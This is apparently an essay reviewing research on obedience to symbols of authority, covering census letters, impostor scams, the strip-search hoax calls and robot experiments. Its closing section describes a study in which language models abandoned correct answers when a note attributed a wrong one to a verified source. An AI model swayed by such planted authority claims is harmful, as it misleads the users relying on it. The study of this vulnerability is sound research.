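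The 20 points and the 13.5 points measure different things, so the difference between them is not the effect of the law itself. A household can respond to a change in the law only if it learns of it, and in 2003 the letters changed along with the law, so neither figure isolates the law's effect from that of the letters. The 2003 letters told people that they were free to refuse, whereas the softened letters of 2015 just said less about the duty to respond. Reminding people that they have a choice can lower compliance a great deal, as the beetle experiment showed. The 2003 survey also had no internet option.

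These trials also did not test a false claim. The Bureau could truthfully say that the law required an answer, and people who doubted it could look it up. The trials don't show whether an unknown company that printed the same words would get fewer replies because few people would believe it, or nearly as many because most people never check.

The trials also cannot show whether people feared a penalty or thought that the government had a right to their answers. The most emphatic letters of 2018 warned in bold type that an interviewer might contact anyone who did not reply, which gave people a practical reason to comply as well as a legal one. A small reward can also raise response rates. Dillman reports an experiment in Washington State in which 31 per cent of people answered a survey online when the letter included five dollars, compared with 13 per cent when it did not. He suggests that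 the legal duty may raise responses to the government's survey much as cash does for other surveys.

The Bureau telephoned households that had not replied, then sent interviewers to a sample of the remaining addresses. After this follow-up, the final response rate was 95.4 per cent with the usual materials and 93.8 per cent with the softened ones, so most of the earlier 13.5-point gap had closed. The notice mainly led people to answer without a call or visit. A visit costs about 15 times as much as a reply by mail or internet, and Oliver and colleagues estimated that the softened materials would cost the Bureau an extra $22.4 million a year. An impostor who relies on letters has no interviewers to send to people who ignore them.

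People do not seem to notice how much the legal wording affects them. In interviews about draft letters (U.S. Census Bureau, 2003), some readers of the mandatory version did not understand that the survey was mandatory. Readers of both versions tended to think their own view of the survey would influence them more than the law would.

The wording also works in areas where people are usually less cooperative. In 2018, the most emphatic version raised the response rate by 4.1 percentage points in areas that normally respond well and by 6.3 points in areas that respond poorly, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 2003 change had a somewhat larger effect in cooperative areas, where the share of interviews that required a visit rose by 13 points, compared with 10 elsewhere.

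### What official mail is supposed to look like

The Census Bureau has also tested the appearance of its mail and found that an attractive design can lower the response rate. Dillman describes trials from the 1990s in which bright yellow envelopes and forms, designed to look like marketing, did worse than plain official ones. One yellow version with a vertical layout lowered the response rate by 5 percentage points. Another lowered it by 9 points despite having the same size and shape as the official form, so an unusual shape cannot explain the loss. In interviews, people said the materials did not match what they expected from the government.

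People's stated reactions show the same pattern. In an exercise in the *2014 ACS Evaluation Report*, 31 per cent of participants who saw a postcard with a large picture of the Lincoln Memorial said they would put it in the bin. Elsewhere in the report, 58 per cent of those who saw an official-looking envelope fully agreed that it was "urgent", compared with 33 per cent for the existing design. Neither result shows what people would do with real mail at home.

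In *2021 ACS Strategic Framework Mail Materials Test*, Oliver, Contard and Barth (2023) sent households either the standard materials or one of four new designs. One design used icons, one used columns with green headings, one had pictures in a sidebar, and the fourth had short letters in black type with no graphics. Only the plain letters had a higher response rate than the standard materials by the time interviewers began their visits, and the difference was 1.4 points (interval about 0.4 to 2.4). The plain letters had been 4.3 points ahead early on, but the lead narrowed after a later postcard.

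The trial compared whole packages, so it cannot show whether the plain letters did better because they looked governmental or because they were quicker to read. *Logos and inserts can reduce survey return rates* reports a smaller effect in California. Adding both a sponsor's logo to the envelope and a motivational insert lowered returns by about 1.3 points, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of two comparisons.

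The yellow forms and the memo experiment suggest that a document is more effective when it looks like what its supposed sender normally sends. This fits less well with the idea that any strong symbol triggers obedience. People seem to make at least a quick judgment about whether a document fits its sender, though a practised glance at an envelope may take no more thought than Cialdini's shortcut. A deadline is one of the few additions that have helped. Oliver, Contard and Barth cite a 2019 trial in which printing a due date inside and outside the final reminder raised the response rate.

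### An agency that did not exist

*Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (Yu, Mottola and colleagues, 2023) used an invented government agency, whereas the census trials involve a real one. The researchers called it the U.S. Retirement Protection Task Force and said it protected people's pension and health benefits. They tested 644 older adults in the Chicago area, with an average age of 86, who already belonged to a long-running study of ageing. Nobody warned the participants about the trial, and the pandemic delayed the planned debriefing.

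Between October and December 2021, the researchers posted everyone two letters, a month apart, about a possible problem with the recipient's account. They also sent two emails to each of the 223 people whose email addresses they had, and a live agent tried to telephone every person up to two times. The letters and emails gave a website and a free telephone number.

Of the 644 people, 186 answered a call from the agent and 17 rang the number themselves. Yu and colleagues used these conversations to sort everyone into three groups.

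- **No engagement.** 441 people (68.5 per cent) neither answered nor called.
- **Sceptical engagement.** 97 people (15.1 per cent) spoke to the agent but questioned the approach or refused to cooperate, and gave nothing away.
- **Conversion.** 106 people (16.4 per cent) spoke without scepticism, confirmed details about their account or gave part of their Social Security number.

Nearly three quarters of the last group, or about 12 per cent of all 644 people, gave personal information that a criminal might have used. Almost 5 per cent of the 644 gave the last four digits of their Social Security number.

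Some of the large group that did not engage probably never heard the agency's name, because they were out or never answer calls from unknown numbers, so the group should not be counted as having resisted the agency. Among the 203 people who spoke to the agent, 52 per cent converted (interval 45 to 59). That rate can't be applied to the others, because people who answer unknown callers may be more trusting than those who don't. People who rang the number were more likely to convert (12 of 17) than those who answered a call (94 of 186), as one would expect if they already believed the letter or email.

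The telephone records may also miss some people the letters convinced. The website had 246 visits, but the researchers could identify only 20 participants because the other visitors did not enter their access codes. Some visitors may have been checking whether the agency was genuine.

Knowledge again seems to offer some protection. People who converted had the lowest awareness of scams, even when the researchers left out those with dementia. The sceptical group scored highest on financial literacy, at 80 per cent against 73 per cent for those who converted, though this difference was no longer significant without the participants with dementia. The groups did not differ significantly in age, education, loneliness or general trust. These are only associations, unlike the effect of the warning in the office-key experiment.

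Yu and colleagues think their rates are probably too low, because real fraudsters use the names of real agencies and put more pressure on people. Their sample was also unusually well educated. But the participants had agreed to yearly examinations by researchers, which may have made them more willing than most people to answer questions from an official-sounding stranger.

Every approach claimed to come from a government agency, so the trial can't show how much that claim added to the 12 per cent disclosure rate. A caller from an unknown private company might have done almost as well with the same story about a problem with the account. The trial does show that an impostor can succeed without the name of a familiar institution, as the unfamiliar "Manchester Explorer" uniform had already suggested.

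### Opening, clicking and handing something over

Yu and colleagues recorded several stages of the same deception, and the rates differ so much that a scam can look very successful or hardly successful depending on which stage is counted.

| What people did | Number | Share of those approached in that way |
|---|---|---|
| Opened an email | 143 of 223 | 64% |
| Clicked the link in it | 8 of 223 | 4% |
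| Spoke to the agent by telephone | 203 of 644 | 32% |
| Spoke without scepticism, or confirmed or gave details | 106 of 644 | 16% |
| Gave personal information | About 77 of 644 | 12% |
| Gave the last four digits of their Social Security number | About 30 of 644 | Just under 5% |

Counting opened emails instead of clicks would have given a rate about 18 times as high. The telephone figures fall less steeply, perhaps because a person on the phone has to answer the next question or refuse it, while someone reading an email can stop.

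Nobody in the trial lost money, and the agent did not ask for any. Disclosing information is closer to real harm than clicking a link, but it still differs from paying. A person can give four digits in seconds without thinking of them as valuable. Sending money usually takes more steps, which leaves time for second thoughts or for a bank clerk or relative to object. The photocopier experiment suggests that cues that secure a small favour may fail to secure a larger one, so a symbol of authority may increase payments less than it increases clicks.

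Clicking is especially hard to interpret. Some people click because they believe the sender, and others because they are curious or want to see whether the page looks genuine. An employee might follow a link from a supposed IT department, see a strange login page and close it. That employee has done little of what the sender wanted, although a click alone can sometimes expose a computer to attack. A phishing trial should therefore also record whether people enter a password and whether they report the email.

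Comparing an email from a senior manager with one that offers a prize or appeals to friendship does not measure how much authority adds to compliance, because both emails contain an appeal. If 10 per cent of employees clicked on each, but only 2 per cent would have clicked on a neutral email, authority would have added 8 percentage points despite doing no better than the other appeals. Emails with different appeals usually also differ in topic, and people may click on a message about their salary because the topic interests them.

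The effect of authority symbols is harder to isolate in workplaces than in a street experiment with a guard's uniform, which mostly avoids two complications. An employee may suffer for ignoring a genuine instruction from a manager, so a fake email in the manager's name carries some coercive power, as Dr Smith's call to the nurses did. The same applies to fraud in which fake executives ask staff to transfer money. Employees may also click on an email from a familiar sender out of routine, because they deal with similar emails every day. The memo experiment suggests that a familiar form can matter more than a commanding one.

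Researchers also have to keep people from expecting a test. *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype* told enrolled adults that the study was about how well they "understand themselves and others", then sent simulated phishing emails to their usual accounts. The alternative is to ask people what they would do. *Compliance with mass marketing solicitation* did this with a fraudulent prize letter and found that trying to change how people thought about the letter did not alter their stated intentions. Its researchers acknowledge that they couldn't verify whether anyone would really have called the number. People predict their own obedience badly, so a stated intention is an even weaker measure than a click.

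## Records of real impostors

Researchers can ask people only for acts that cause little harm or loss, or that an observer can stop in time, as one did with the nurses in Hofling's study. Police files, court rulings and fraud statistics record people causing or suffering much greater harm or loss by obeying impostors who had no power to punish a refusal.

### The strip-search telephone calls

Between 1994 and 2004, a man posing as a police officer telephoned American restaurants and shops and persuaded managers to strip-search their employees. In the Kentucky Court of Appeals ruling *McDonald's Corporation v. Ogborn*, Judge Acree (2009) wrote that more than thirty calls to McDonald's restaurants alone had succeeded. According to WHAS11, a Kentucky television station, detectives attributed at least 70 searches to the caller over nine years, in as many as 30 states. The Lawrence Journal-World's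 *Strip-search hoax creates headaches for restaurants* reports that he sometimes posed as a company official instead, and in Arizona he had a Taco Bell manager search a 17-year-old customer.

The best-documented call reached the McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky, on 9 April 2004. The caller told Donna Summers, an assistant manager, that he was investigating the theft of a purse or wallet. Summers thought his description of the thief fit Louise Ogborn, an 18-year-old employee. On his instructions, she told Ogborn she could either be searched in the office or be arrested and searched at the police station. Ogborn emptied her pockets and gave up her car keys and phone, then gradually undressed. Summers took her clothes out of the room, leaving her only an apron to cover herself.

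Summers had a busy restaurant to run, so the caller asked for a man to watch Ogborn. The first man, a cook named Jason Bradley, spoke to the caller and walked out. Summers then sent for her fiancé, Walter Nix, who did not work there. Nix followed the caller's instructions for nearly two hours, beating and sexually assaulting Ogborn while she objected and asked to leave.

After Nix left, Summers brought in Thomas Simms, a maintenance man, who also refused. According to ABC News' *Strip-Search Case Closed?* (2006), she then called her own manager, Lisa Siddons. The caller had claimed that Siddons was on another line all along, but Siddons had been asleep. By then, Ogborn had been in the office for more than three hours.

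The caller asked four people to search or guard Ogborn, and two refused. A refusal alone did not protect her, because the caller needed only one willing person at a time and Summers kept finding replacements. Bradley told Summers in strong language that the situation was unacceptable, but went back to work. Simms's refusal helped end the call because it led others to question whether the caller was a policeman.

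Bradley and Simms joined late, so the caller's first request to them was already extreme. The caller had first asked Summers to search an employee's pockets. This difference suggests that small steps made obedience easier, but Nix also joined late and obeyed. He later testified that he thought he was following an officer's orders, which was also the account most likely to reduce his blame.

Summers's obedience is better evidence than Ogborn's of what a symbol can do by itself. The caller had no power over anyone in the building, so the false title had to convince Summers, who then used her real power over Ogborn on the caller's behalf. Acree noted that Ogborn faced the "real authority of her supervisors" as well as a false claim of police authority. She also had no clothes, thought the door was locked and had someone standing between her and it.

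### Who the courts held responsible

Nix received five years in prison for sexual abuse, sexual misconduct and unlawful imprisonment. McDonald's fired Summers, and she received probation after an Alford plea, in which a defendant admits no guilt but accepts that the evidence is strong enough to convict. Prosecutors charged a Florida prison guard with offences connected to the call, but a jury acquitted him of all charges in 2006, and no court has established who the caller was.

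Police disagreed about whether other managers were culprits or victims. The Associated Press reports that none of the managers deceived at four Wendy's restaurants in Massachusetts faced criminal charges, because police regarded them as victims. The Arizona sheriff investigating the Taco Bell search thought managers who fell for the hoax should face charges if the facts warranted it.

Ogborn and Summers both won damages from McDonald's for failing to warn them. The jury awarded Ogborn about $1.1 million in compensation and $5 million in punitive damages. The appeals court upheld both sums but reduced Summers's punitive damages, which the jury had set at $1 million. In March 2010, McDonald's dropped a further appeal and settled with Ogborn. Insurance Journal (2010) reports that the two sides agreed to withdraw the $5 million punitive award.

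The court found evidence that McDonald's knew about the calls and deliberately did not warn its restaurants, although it trained staff to cooperate with the police. McDonald's disputed this in a statement printed in ABC News' *McDonald's Response* (2005), quoting a passage from its operations manual that forbade such searches and told staff to report any request for one to the local police. None of the Mount Washington employees ABC News interviewed remembered seeing the warning. Both accounts could be true if few employees read the manual. Even the direct warning in the office-key experiment became less effective over time.

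### The missing denominator

The caller's success rate can't be calculated from his 70 successes because nobody knows how many restaurants he tried. A manager who hangs up on a crank caller has little reason to tell the police. Overlawyered, a legal blog, describes him as ringing dozens of restaurants until he found someone who believed him, but gives no exact count.

| Calls made | Success rate | Average pace over nine years |
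|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70% | About one a month |
| 700 | 10% | About three a fortnight |
| 7,000 | 1% | About two a day |

One man with a phone card could have made 100 calls or 7,000, because a failed call may last only a minute. If he made 100, most managers obeyed a caller who claimed to be a policeman, but if he made 7,000, only 1% did.

Persistence can make up for a low rate. If each manager has the same probability p of complying, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n managers complies is

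1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each call has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 100 independent calls succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. A caller who loses nothing by failing can therefore do great harm even if almost nobody believes the claim.

A Utah case provides a rare partial count of failed calls alongside a successful one. In October 2003, the staff of an Applebee's near Salt Lake City made a waitress undress after a caller threatened them with arrest. Deseret News (2003) reports that two other local Applebee's had dismissed the same caller. At one success in three calls, 70 successes would imply about 210 calls. That estimate may be too low, because deputies learned of the two refusals while investigating the search, and calls to a town where every manager hung up would have left no police file.

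Adding the four Massachusetts restaurants would raise the figure to five successes in seven, or 71 per cent, but it would be no more reliable, because police had investigated those calls for the same reason. A Utah deputy's remark that people fall for the prank "more often than not" may reflect the same bias. The number of successes is also uncertain, because some victims may have been too ashamed to report a search and managers who had carried one out had reason to keep quiet.

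The records show that a voice on the telephone can lead people to commit serious abuse, but not how often such a call would succeed.

### Forged emergency data requests

Technology companies sometimes give police a customer's data without the usual checks because someone may be in immediate danger. The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024) explains that these emergency requests bypass additional reviews of their legitimacy. PYMNTS's *FBI Alerts Companies About Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* notes that reports of hackers using police email accounts date back to 2022. By November 2024 the FBI was warning that criminals were sending false requests from hacked government accounts, exposing customers' personal information.

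The FBI's warning does not give the number of false requests or the share that succeeded. Several of its examples come from online posts by criminals selling access to accounts or offering lessons, who had reason to exaggerate how well the method worked. In the one case where the FBI names a company, PayPal refused a March 2024 request that was supposedly for a child-trafficking investigation. This failure is on record partly because a criminal had posted photographs of the request online.

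An employee who grants such a request may be exercising reasonable judgment. Police do ask companies for data, but they do not ask restaurant managers to undress employees. A message from a genuine police account is also much better evidence than a stranger's claim on the telephone. Wrongly refusing a request can have terrible consequences. According to the FBI, criminals sent requests in December 2023 warning that someone would suffer greatly or die unless the company answered immediately. An employee might comply more out of fear for that person than deference to the police.

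The FBI advised companies to examine emergency requests critically, including their signatures, logos and legal references. If they doubted a request, it advised them to contact both the sender and the authority it supposedly came from. Contacting the authority separately matters because a reply to a hacked account may reach the impostor. The FBI also recommended longer passwords and login checks that resist phishing. Krebs on Security (2024) describes the warning as a call for police departments and governments worldwide to secure their email.

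### Reported losses to government impostors

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, collects fraud reports from the public and other organisations. Reported losses to government impostors rose from $789 million in 2024 to about $920 million in 2025 (FTC, 2026). Reported losses to all impostors in 2025 were $3.5 billion, including nearly $1 billion to business impostors, among whom bank impostors took the most. Banks have no right to give customers orders, so people can apparently lose as much money to impostors who seem helpful and expert as to those who seem to have state power.

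Reports of government impostors rose by 40 per cent in 2025, which the FTC (2026) attributes partly to false messages about unpaid road tolls. Losses rose by only 17 per cent, so the average loss per report fell by about a sixth.

The FBI's *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (2026) reports nearly 61,000 complaints and more than $1.6 billion in losses between January 2025 and July 2026, an average of about $26,000 per complaint. The two agencies' totals cannot be added, because one victim may appear in both. The FBI also gives figures for some of the stories that impostors used. The averages below are losses divided by complaints.

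| The impostor's story | Complaints | Reported losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passport or licence is expiring | 496 | $348,000 | $700 |
| The victim missed jury duty or a court date | 6,833 | $36 million | $5,300 |
| A medical practitioner's licence is at risk | 3,322 | $37 million | $11,000 |
| Foreign police or diplomats are threatening action | 1,809 | $140 million | $77,000 |

The foreign-police scams sometimes include fake uniforms and mock government offices to make the story more convincing. The high losses may have explanations other than these props. The impostors also threatened people with extradition or the loss of a passport, and their victims found it hard to check on an official overseas. They may also have chosen richer victims, and a few very large losses can greatly raise an average.

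Reported losses leave out people who lost money and didn't report it. An FTC official quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* said reported losses were just a fraction of actual losses. They also leave out non-financial harm, including most of the harm at Mount Washington.

Records capture only some failed attempts, because many people who delete a fake toll message never report it. Even so, most impostor scams reported in 2025 caused no financial loss, according to *Imposter Scams Led Fraud Reports to the FTC for Fifth Straight Year* (Agostino, 2026). The FTC found that among people who reported fraud of any kind, the share who had lost money rose from 27 per cent in 2023 to 38 per cent in 2024. Fraudsters may have become more convincing, or fewer people may have reported the attempts they saw through.

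### What the successes have in common

The impostors in these cases often kept their victims away from anyone who might object. At Mount Washington, Ogborn was in a back office without her phone. Other staff were a few steps away, but the caller controlled what Summers knew about the investigation. The FBI reports that people posing as officials keep victims on the line throughout the scam and urge them not to tell relatives, banks or the police.

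All three kinds of fraud also rely on time pressure. The restaurant caller threatened immediate arrest, false data requests describe a life in danger, and toll messages threaten a late fee. This pressure makes stopping to check seem risky.

Fewer of these cases involve demands that grow in small steps. A false data request, for example, can succeed in a single step. The pattern is clearest at Mount Washington, where the search began with Ogborn's pockets. Someone who has already agreed to several demands may find it hard to refuse the next without admitting that the earlier ones were wrong.

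Checking was difficult in most of these cases, or at least seemed unnecessary. Summers believed her manager was already on the other line, so she had no obvious reason to call her. When she finally did, that one call exposed the hoax. The FBI tells people to look up an agency's number themselves and never to use contact details the caller supplies.

These features may not explain why the impostors succeeded. Failed calls could have had them too, and the staff at the two Utah restaurants who dismissed the caller may well have heard the same threats. To test the features' effect, researchers would need records of failures as detailed as those of the successes, or experiments that vary one feature at a time. The office-key visitors used small steps and Hofling's caller used time pressure, but neither study tested the same request without that feature.

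## Experiments with robots and chatbots that display authority

The impostors in those fraud records posed as human officials, and their victims believed in the person as well as the office. A machine can display a badge, a title or a company name just as easily, but people who can see that it is a machine know that it isn't a policeman or a doctor. They may still obey it if they take the symbol as a sign that some organisation has put the machine there to do a job, or they may refuse because they think no machine has a right to tell them what to do.

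### A robot at a locked door

*Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) came close to repeating Bickman's street experiment with a machine. In March 2016, the researchers placed a wheeled robot outside two Harvard dormitories, at doors that opened only with an authorised card, and had it ask people to let it in. A hidden operator steered it and chose its replies. The robot was plain in one version of the experiment, while in the other it carried a box of cookies and the name of a fictitious delivery company, Robot Grub, and said it was making a delivery.

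Among people who arrived alone, 3 of 16 (19 per cent) let the plain robot in and 16 of 21 (76 per cent) let the delivery robot in. The difference is 57 percentage points, with a confidence interval of about 25 to 75 by Newcombe's method. In Bickman's experiment, pedestrians given the dime order obeyed the guard more often than the civilian by about the same margin.

The company name can't fully explain the effect, because the announcement also gave people a reason for the request and the cookies made it believable. The disguise was also more like the milkman's uniform than the guard's, because delivery companies have no right to give students orders and the robot was asking a favour.

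Groups let the plain robot in on 10 of 14 occasions, far more often than people alone did, and the delivery robot on 8 of 10. Being in a group may have made the students bolder or more willing to play along. Because groups already admitted the plain robot so often, the disguise could not raise the rate by much.

People's opinions of the robot were a poor predictor of whether they helped it. Eight individuals and seven groups mentioned that it might be a bomb, and 13 of these 15 helped it anyway. The contradiction is somewhat exaggerated because the researchers asked those who had helped about their worries but asked the others only why they had refused. Even so, the university had emailed students less than a week earlier to warn them about thieves who follow residents inside.

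Booth and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which all 26 participants followed a robot during a simulated emergency, including some it had previously led along obviously roundabout routes. Several said its illuminated sign, which identified it as an emergency guide, had made it seem legitimate. The experiment didn't test a robot without the sign, so it can't show how many people would have followed the robot anyway.

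### A robot in charge of the session

People may be less receptive to a machine that claims to be in charge. Saunderson and Nejat (2021), in *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, tested this with Pepper, a humanoid robot, and 32 people aged 18 to 41. The participants did attention and memory tasks that were hard enough to leave them unsure. Each gave a first answer, heard Pepper's suggestion and then gave a final answer. The researchers measured how much the suggestion changed the participants' answers.

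University of Toronto's *If robots need to persuade humans, they shouldn't resemble authority figures* describes an experiment that varied two kinds of authority. Formal authority comes from a role, such as boss or teacher. For half of the participants, the robot Pepper played the researcher and was the only "person" they dealt with. For the other half, Saunderson was the researcher and Pepper assisted. Real authority, as the researchers called it, was control over rewards and punishments. Pepper offered all participants money for correct answers in one round and imposed financial penalties for wrong answers in another.

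Pepper was more persuasive as a helper than as the researcher. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* puts the helper's persuasiveness at about 60 per cent with both sexes, and the researcher's at about 25 per cent with men and 45 per cent with women. Rewards also worked better than penalties, though practice or fatigue may have contributed if everyone received the rewards first.

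Saunderson had expected the opposite, because people usually defer more to a person in authority than to a peer. He suggests that authority needs legitimacy, which depends on trust and a sense of shared identity, and that people have neither with a robot they have just met. This resembles Haslam and Reicher's "engaged followership" account of Milgram's experiments. Saunderson also thinks that men in particular may have felt threatened. The difference between men and women is the least certain part of the result, because each role had only 16 people, perhaps eight of each sex.

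The two roles differed in more than title. When Pepper was the helper, a human scientist introduced it, which put his authority behind its suggestions. When Pepper was in charge, people entered a room, looked for the person running the study and found no one. Saunderson, watching by camera, saw that most were visibly uncomfortable for up to two minutes. The experiment therefore compares a robot that a person has vouched for with a robot on its own, and the first may be more persuasive regardless of its title.

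Changing an answer also differs from obeying an order. These participants had money at stake and had to decide whether Pepper knew better than they did. That is a judgment about expertise, and being in charge of a session does not improve a robot's memory for a sequence of items.

### Guards, punishments and height

*Robot authority and human obedience* (Agrawal and Williams, 2017) describes an experiment in which a robot gave people an instruction that a guard might give. On two Sunday afternoons, a two-armed robot stood in front of an exit from a public building and told people that the exit was closed and that they should use another one 30 metres away. People could still walk round the robot and leave.

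In a preliminary version, the robot spoke and held up a sign, and 29 of 37 people (78 per cent) took the other exit. In the main version it had no sign, but it rose higher and spread its arms when someone kept coming, and 29 of 48 people (60 per cent) obeyed. People rated the main version as more aggressive, so they evidently noticed the threatening movements, but they were no more likely to obey. The 18-point drop has an uncertainty interval of about −1 to 37 points, and the loss of the sign could explain it just as well as the arm movements could. Within the main version, people who obeyed and people who didn't saw about the same amount of aggression.

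These rates do not show how much the unfamiliar robot increased compliance, because a paper notice on the door might have turned away just as many people. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (McClurg, 2025) cites the experiment as evidence that people obey a more human-like guard. The people who obeyed did rate the robot as slightly more human than those who did not (2.74 against 2.55 out of 5), but the difference was far from significant.

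The ability to punish gives a robot a little real power. In *What Happens When Robots Punish?*, Jois and Wagner (2021) had 40 people sort coloured chips against the clock while wearing a frame that could lock their arms. Anyone who made a mistake or worked too slowly had to stop for ten seconds, and in some rounds the frame locked as well. The machine decided when to punish half of the participants, and the experimenter decided for the other half, using the same frame and a control panel in plain view.

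People complied less often with punishments from the machine than with those from a person. Complying took time away from sorting chips, which could lose them a $3 bonus. The comparison is unusually well controlled, because the restraint was identical and the experimenter sat in the same place throughout. But refusing the experimenter's punishment meant disobeying the person who was watching, while ignoring the machine did not, so part of the difference may be embarrassment at disobeying someone face to face.

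A scolding robot can still be effective in public. Jois and Wagner describe an experiment by Mizumaru and colleagues in which a humanoid robot approached people using their phones while walking and asked them to stop. More of them complied when the robot copied the path human guards take towards someone breaking a rule than when it copied a guard's friendly approach. The reason for the request was obvious, and the way a guard walks up to someone shows why he is there.

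Taller people appear to have more authority, and others tend to comply with them more. In *A Matter of Height*, Faber, Grishko and colleagues (2025) tested whether people also comply more with a taller robot, using one that looks like a serving table. The 44 students in the study thought the experiment was over and were waiting for their course credit when the robot rolled in, carrying a tablet that displayed an invitation to answer 300 questions. The robot was 95 centimetres tall for half of the students and 132 centimetres for the rest.

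Seventeen of 22 students picked up the tablet from the short table and 15 of 22 from the tall one, with no detectable difference between the two. The students who met the short table then answered significantly more questions. Picking up a tablet takes little effort, while each further page took more and offered a chance to stop, so the number of questions answered is closer to a measure of compliance with a demanding request. If the study had recorded only who picked up the tablet, it would have found no effect of height.

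The pattern seen with humans may return when a person speaks through the machine. Faber and colleagues cite a study of robots that carry a remote operator's voice and image, in which operators had less authority when the robot was shorter than the person they were talking to. People may have judged the operator as they would anyone of that height.

### The same instruction from a person and from a machine

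To measure how much authority is lost when a machine replaces a person, researchers need to compare a robot with a human rather than with another robot. In *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to be supervised by a human experimenter or the robot Pepper. Participants changed the extensions of computer files, one after another. If they paused for more than ten seconds, the supervisor urged them to continue.

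SWPS University, where the researchers work, reports that 75 per cent of people obeyed the human and 63 per cent obeyed the robot. It gives no sample size, and each group would need about 110 people for the confidence interval around the 12-point gap to exclude zero. The difference in work done was larger, as people changed an average of 355 files for the human and 224 for the robot, or 37 per cent fewer.

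The average time per file rose from 23 seconds with the human to 82 with the robot. The robot's group still finished nearly two thirds as many files as the human's. If everyone had slowed down equally and worked for the same length of time, they would have finished only about a quarter as many, so a few very slow people probably account for much of the rise. Most participants accepted the robot as a supervisor, but some stayed in their seats and did very little, a difference that counting who obeyed would mostly have missed.

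In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023), either a professor or a robot told people to give electric shocks to someone in the next room. The shocks were fake, and according to Science in Poland, such studies now stop at the tenth button, 150 volts. Obedience was very high in both groups of 20 and did not differ between them.

Because obedience rates were high and the groups were small, the experiment could have missed a real difference. If 18 of 20 people had obeyed in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −21 to 21 percentage points. On Haslam and Reicher's account, obedience may also have been similar because participants who identified with the science could serve it equally well under a robot or a professor, since both represented the same university.

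Earlier experiments in Canada also used dull work. In *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, about half of the participants continued a tedious task on a robot's instructions after expressing a wish to stop. The robot's physical form made no detectable difference. In *Autonomy, Embodiment, and Obedience to Robots*, Geiskkovitch, Seo and Young likewise found no effect of the robot's body or of whether people thought it was acting on its own, and they suggest that its perceived authority matters more. A related study by Cormier and colleagues, which McClurg reviews, found that people protested significantly more to a robot than to a human running the same session.

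### Why the findings conflict

McClurg lists further results, which are mixed. In one study, people were more likely to comply with a robot that seemed to have more authority than the experimenter. In another, people working with a human and a robot were influenced more by whichever held authority.

Much of the conflict arises because these researchers used "authority" to mean quite different things. Saunderson and Nejat varied who ran the session, Agrawal and Williams varied how menacing a guard looked, and Faber and colleagues varied a measurement in centimetres. None of these is a symbol of office, such as a badge. A robot that spreads its arms looks more like a bully than an official, and people who resent being bullied may still respect a uniform.

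The requests also differed in how well they suited the machine's job. A robot with information about which exit is open has a plausible reason to direct people to a different one, and a delivery robot that needs to reach a customer has a plausible reason for its request. It is harder to see why a robot should have the authority to tell people to doubt their own memory, or to punish them for dropping a chip in the wrong box. Most of the successful requests suited the machine's job, which favours the idea that people judge this fit over Cialdini's shortcut. But no study deliberately varied the fit, and the samples are small enough that some of the pattern could be due to chance.

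In nearly all the laboratory experiments, participants had also signed up with a university and could reasonably assume that a scientist had approved the robot's instructions. They may therefore have been obeying the researchers rather than the robot. This is less of a problem in the dormitory and exit experiments, because nobody had recruited the passers-by.

### Sounding like an expert

A chatbot can convey authority only through what it calls itself, how it looks on a screen and how sure it sounds. In *Sense and Sensibility*, González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2025) tested expressed certainty with a talking robot and 40 Swedish high-school students. The students discussed eight true-or-false statements about electric circuits with the robot, which argued for the right answer on six and the wrong answer on two. The robot signalled certainty through wording, speed and facial expression.

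Students ended up agreeing with the robot in 94.4 per cent of cases when it seemed certain, 82.6 per cent when it was neutral and 71.4 per cent when it seemed unsure. The 23-point gap between certain and unsure is about the size of the effects in Bushman's experiments, although the robot experiment used no title or costume.

This result is limited because the robot varied its certainty only on questions it answered correctly, and always sounded neutral on the two it got wrong. The experiment shows that sounding confident helps a robot persuade people of correct answers, but doesn't show whether it would do the same for wrong ones. Students with more experience of AI language models were more likely to follow the robot, especially on the two questions it got wrong. Familiarity with a technology apparently doesn't protect people the way the nurses' familiarity with Valium may have protected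 them.

In *Authoritative Robots*, robot behavior meant to imply an authoritative presence raised compliance even though participants rated the robot's authority lower. Similarly, giving a chatbot a doctor's title or a white coat might make people rate it as more trustworthy without making them more likely to follow its advice, or the reverse. A trust questionnaire at the end of an experiment with a white-coated avatar would therefore be weak evidence of how many people would change a dose or book an appointment.

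The hospital studies suggest how people might respond if such an avatar gave medical advice. Nurses take the title "doctor" to mean that someone may prescribe, while members of the public mainly take it as a sign of expertise. People who know they are reading a chatbot's words also have to decide what a medical title on software could mean. They might take it as proof that doctors had checked the answers, in which case the label would work by suggesting that there were people behind the machine, as the scientist did for Pepper.

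### When the recipient is an AI model

AI models now read and act on web pages, search results and messages from other AI systems, so a claim of authority can reach a model with no person present. Because a model has no career to protect and no reason to be embarrassed, experiments on models rule out some explanations for obedience that are hard to rule out with people.

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions. They then repeated the questions each model had answered correctly, adding a short note that attributed a wrong answer to a verified source. In seven models, the note changed between 45 and 88 per cent of the correct answers to the wrong one. The eighth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, showed no increase in wrong answers.

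This experiment had controls that many of the human studies lack. In the five models whose internal workings the researchers could inspect, a factual note in the same format changed at most 2.9 per cent of answers. In all five, suggesting the wrong answer tentatively had the least effect and attributing it to a verified source had the most, so the authority of the wording mattered as well as the presence of a note.

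In most of the models, a user's claim of expertise had less effect than the source did. Such a claim is the nearest equivalent of a caller announcing that he is a doctor. Kumar and Chopra cite conflicting findings from other researchers on such claims. One group found that stated expertise alone had little effect, while another found that models answering medical questions lost more accuracy when the wrong answer came with stronger professional authority.

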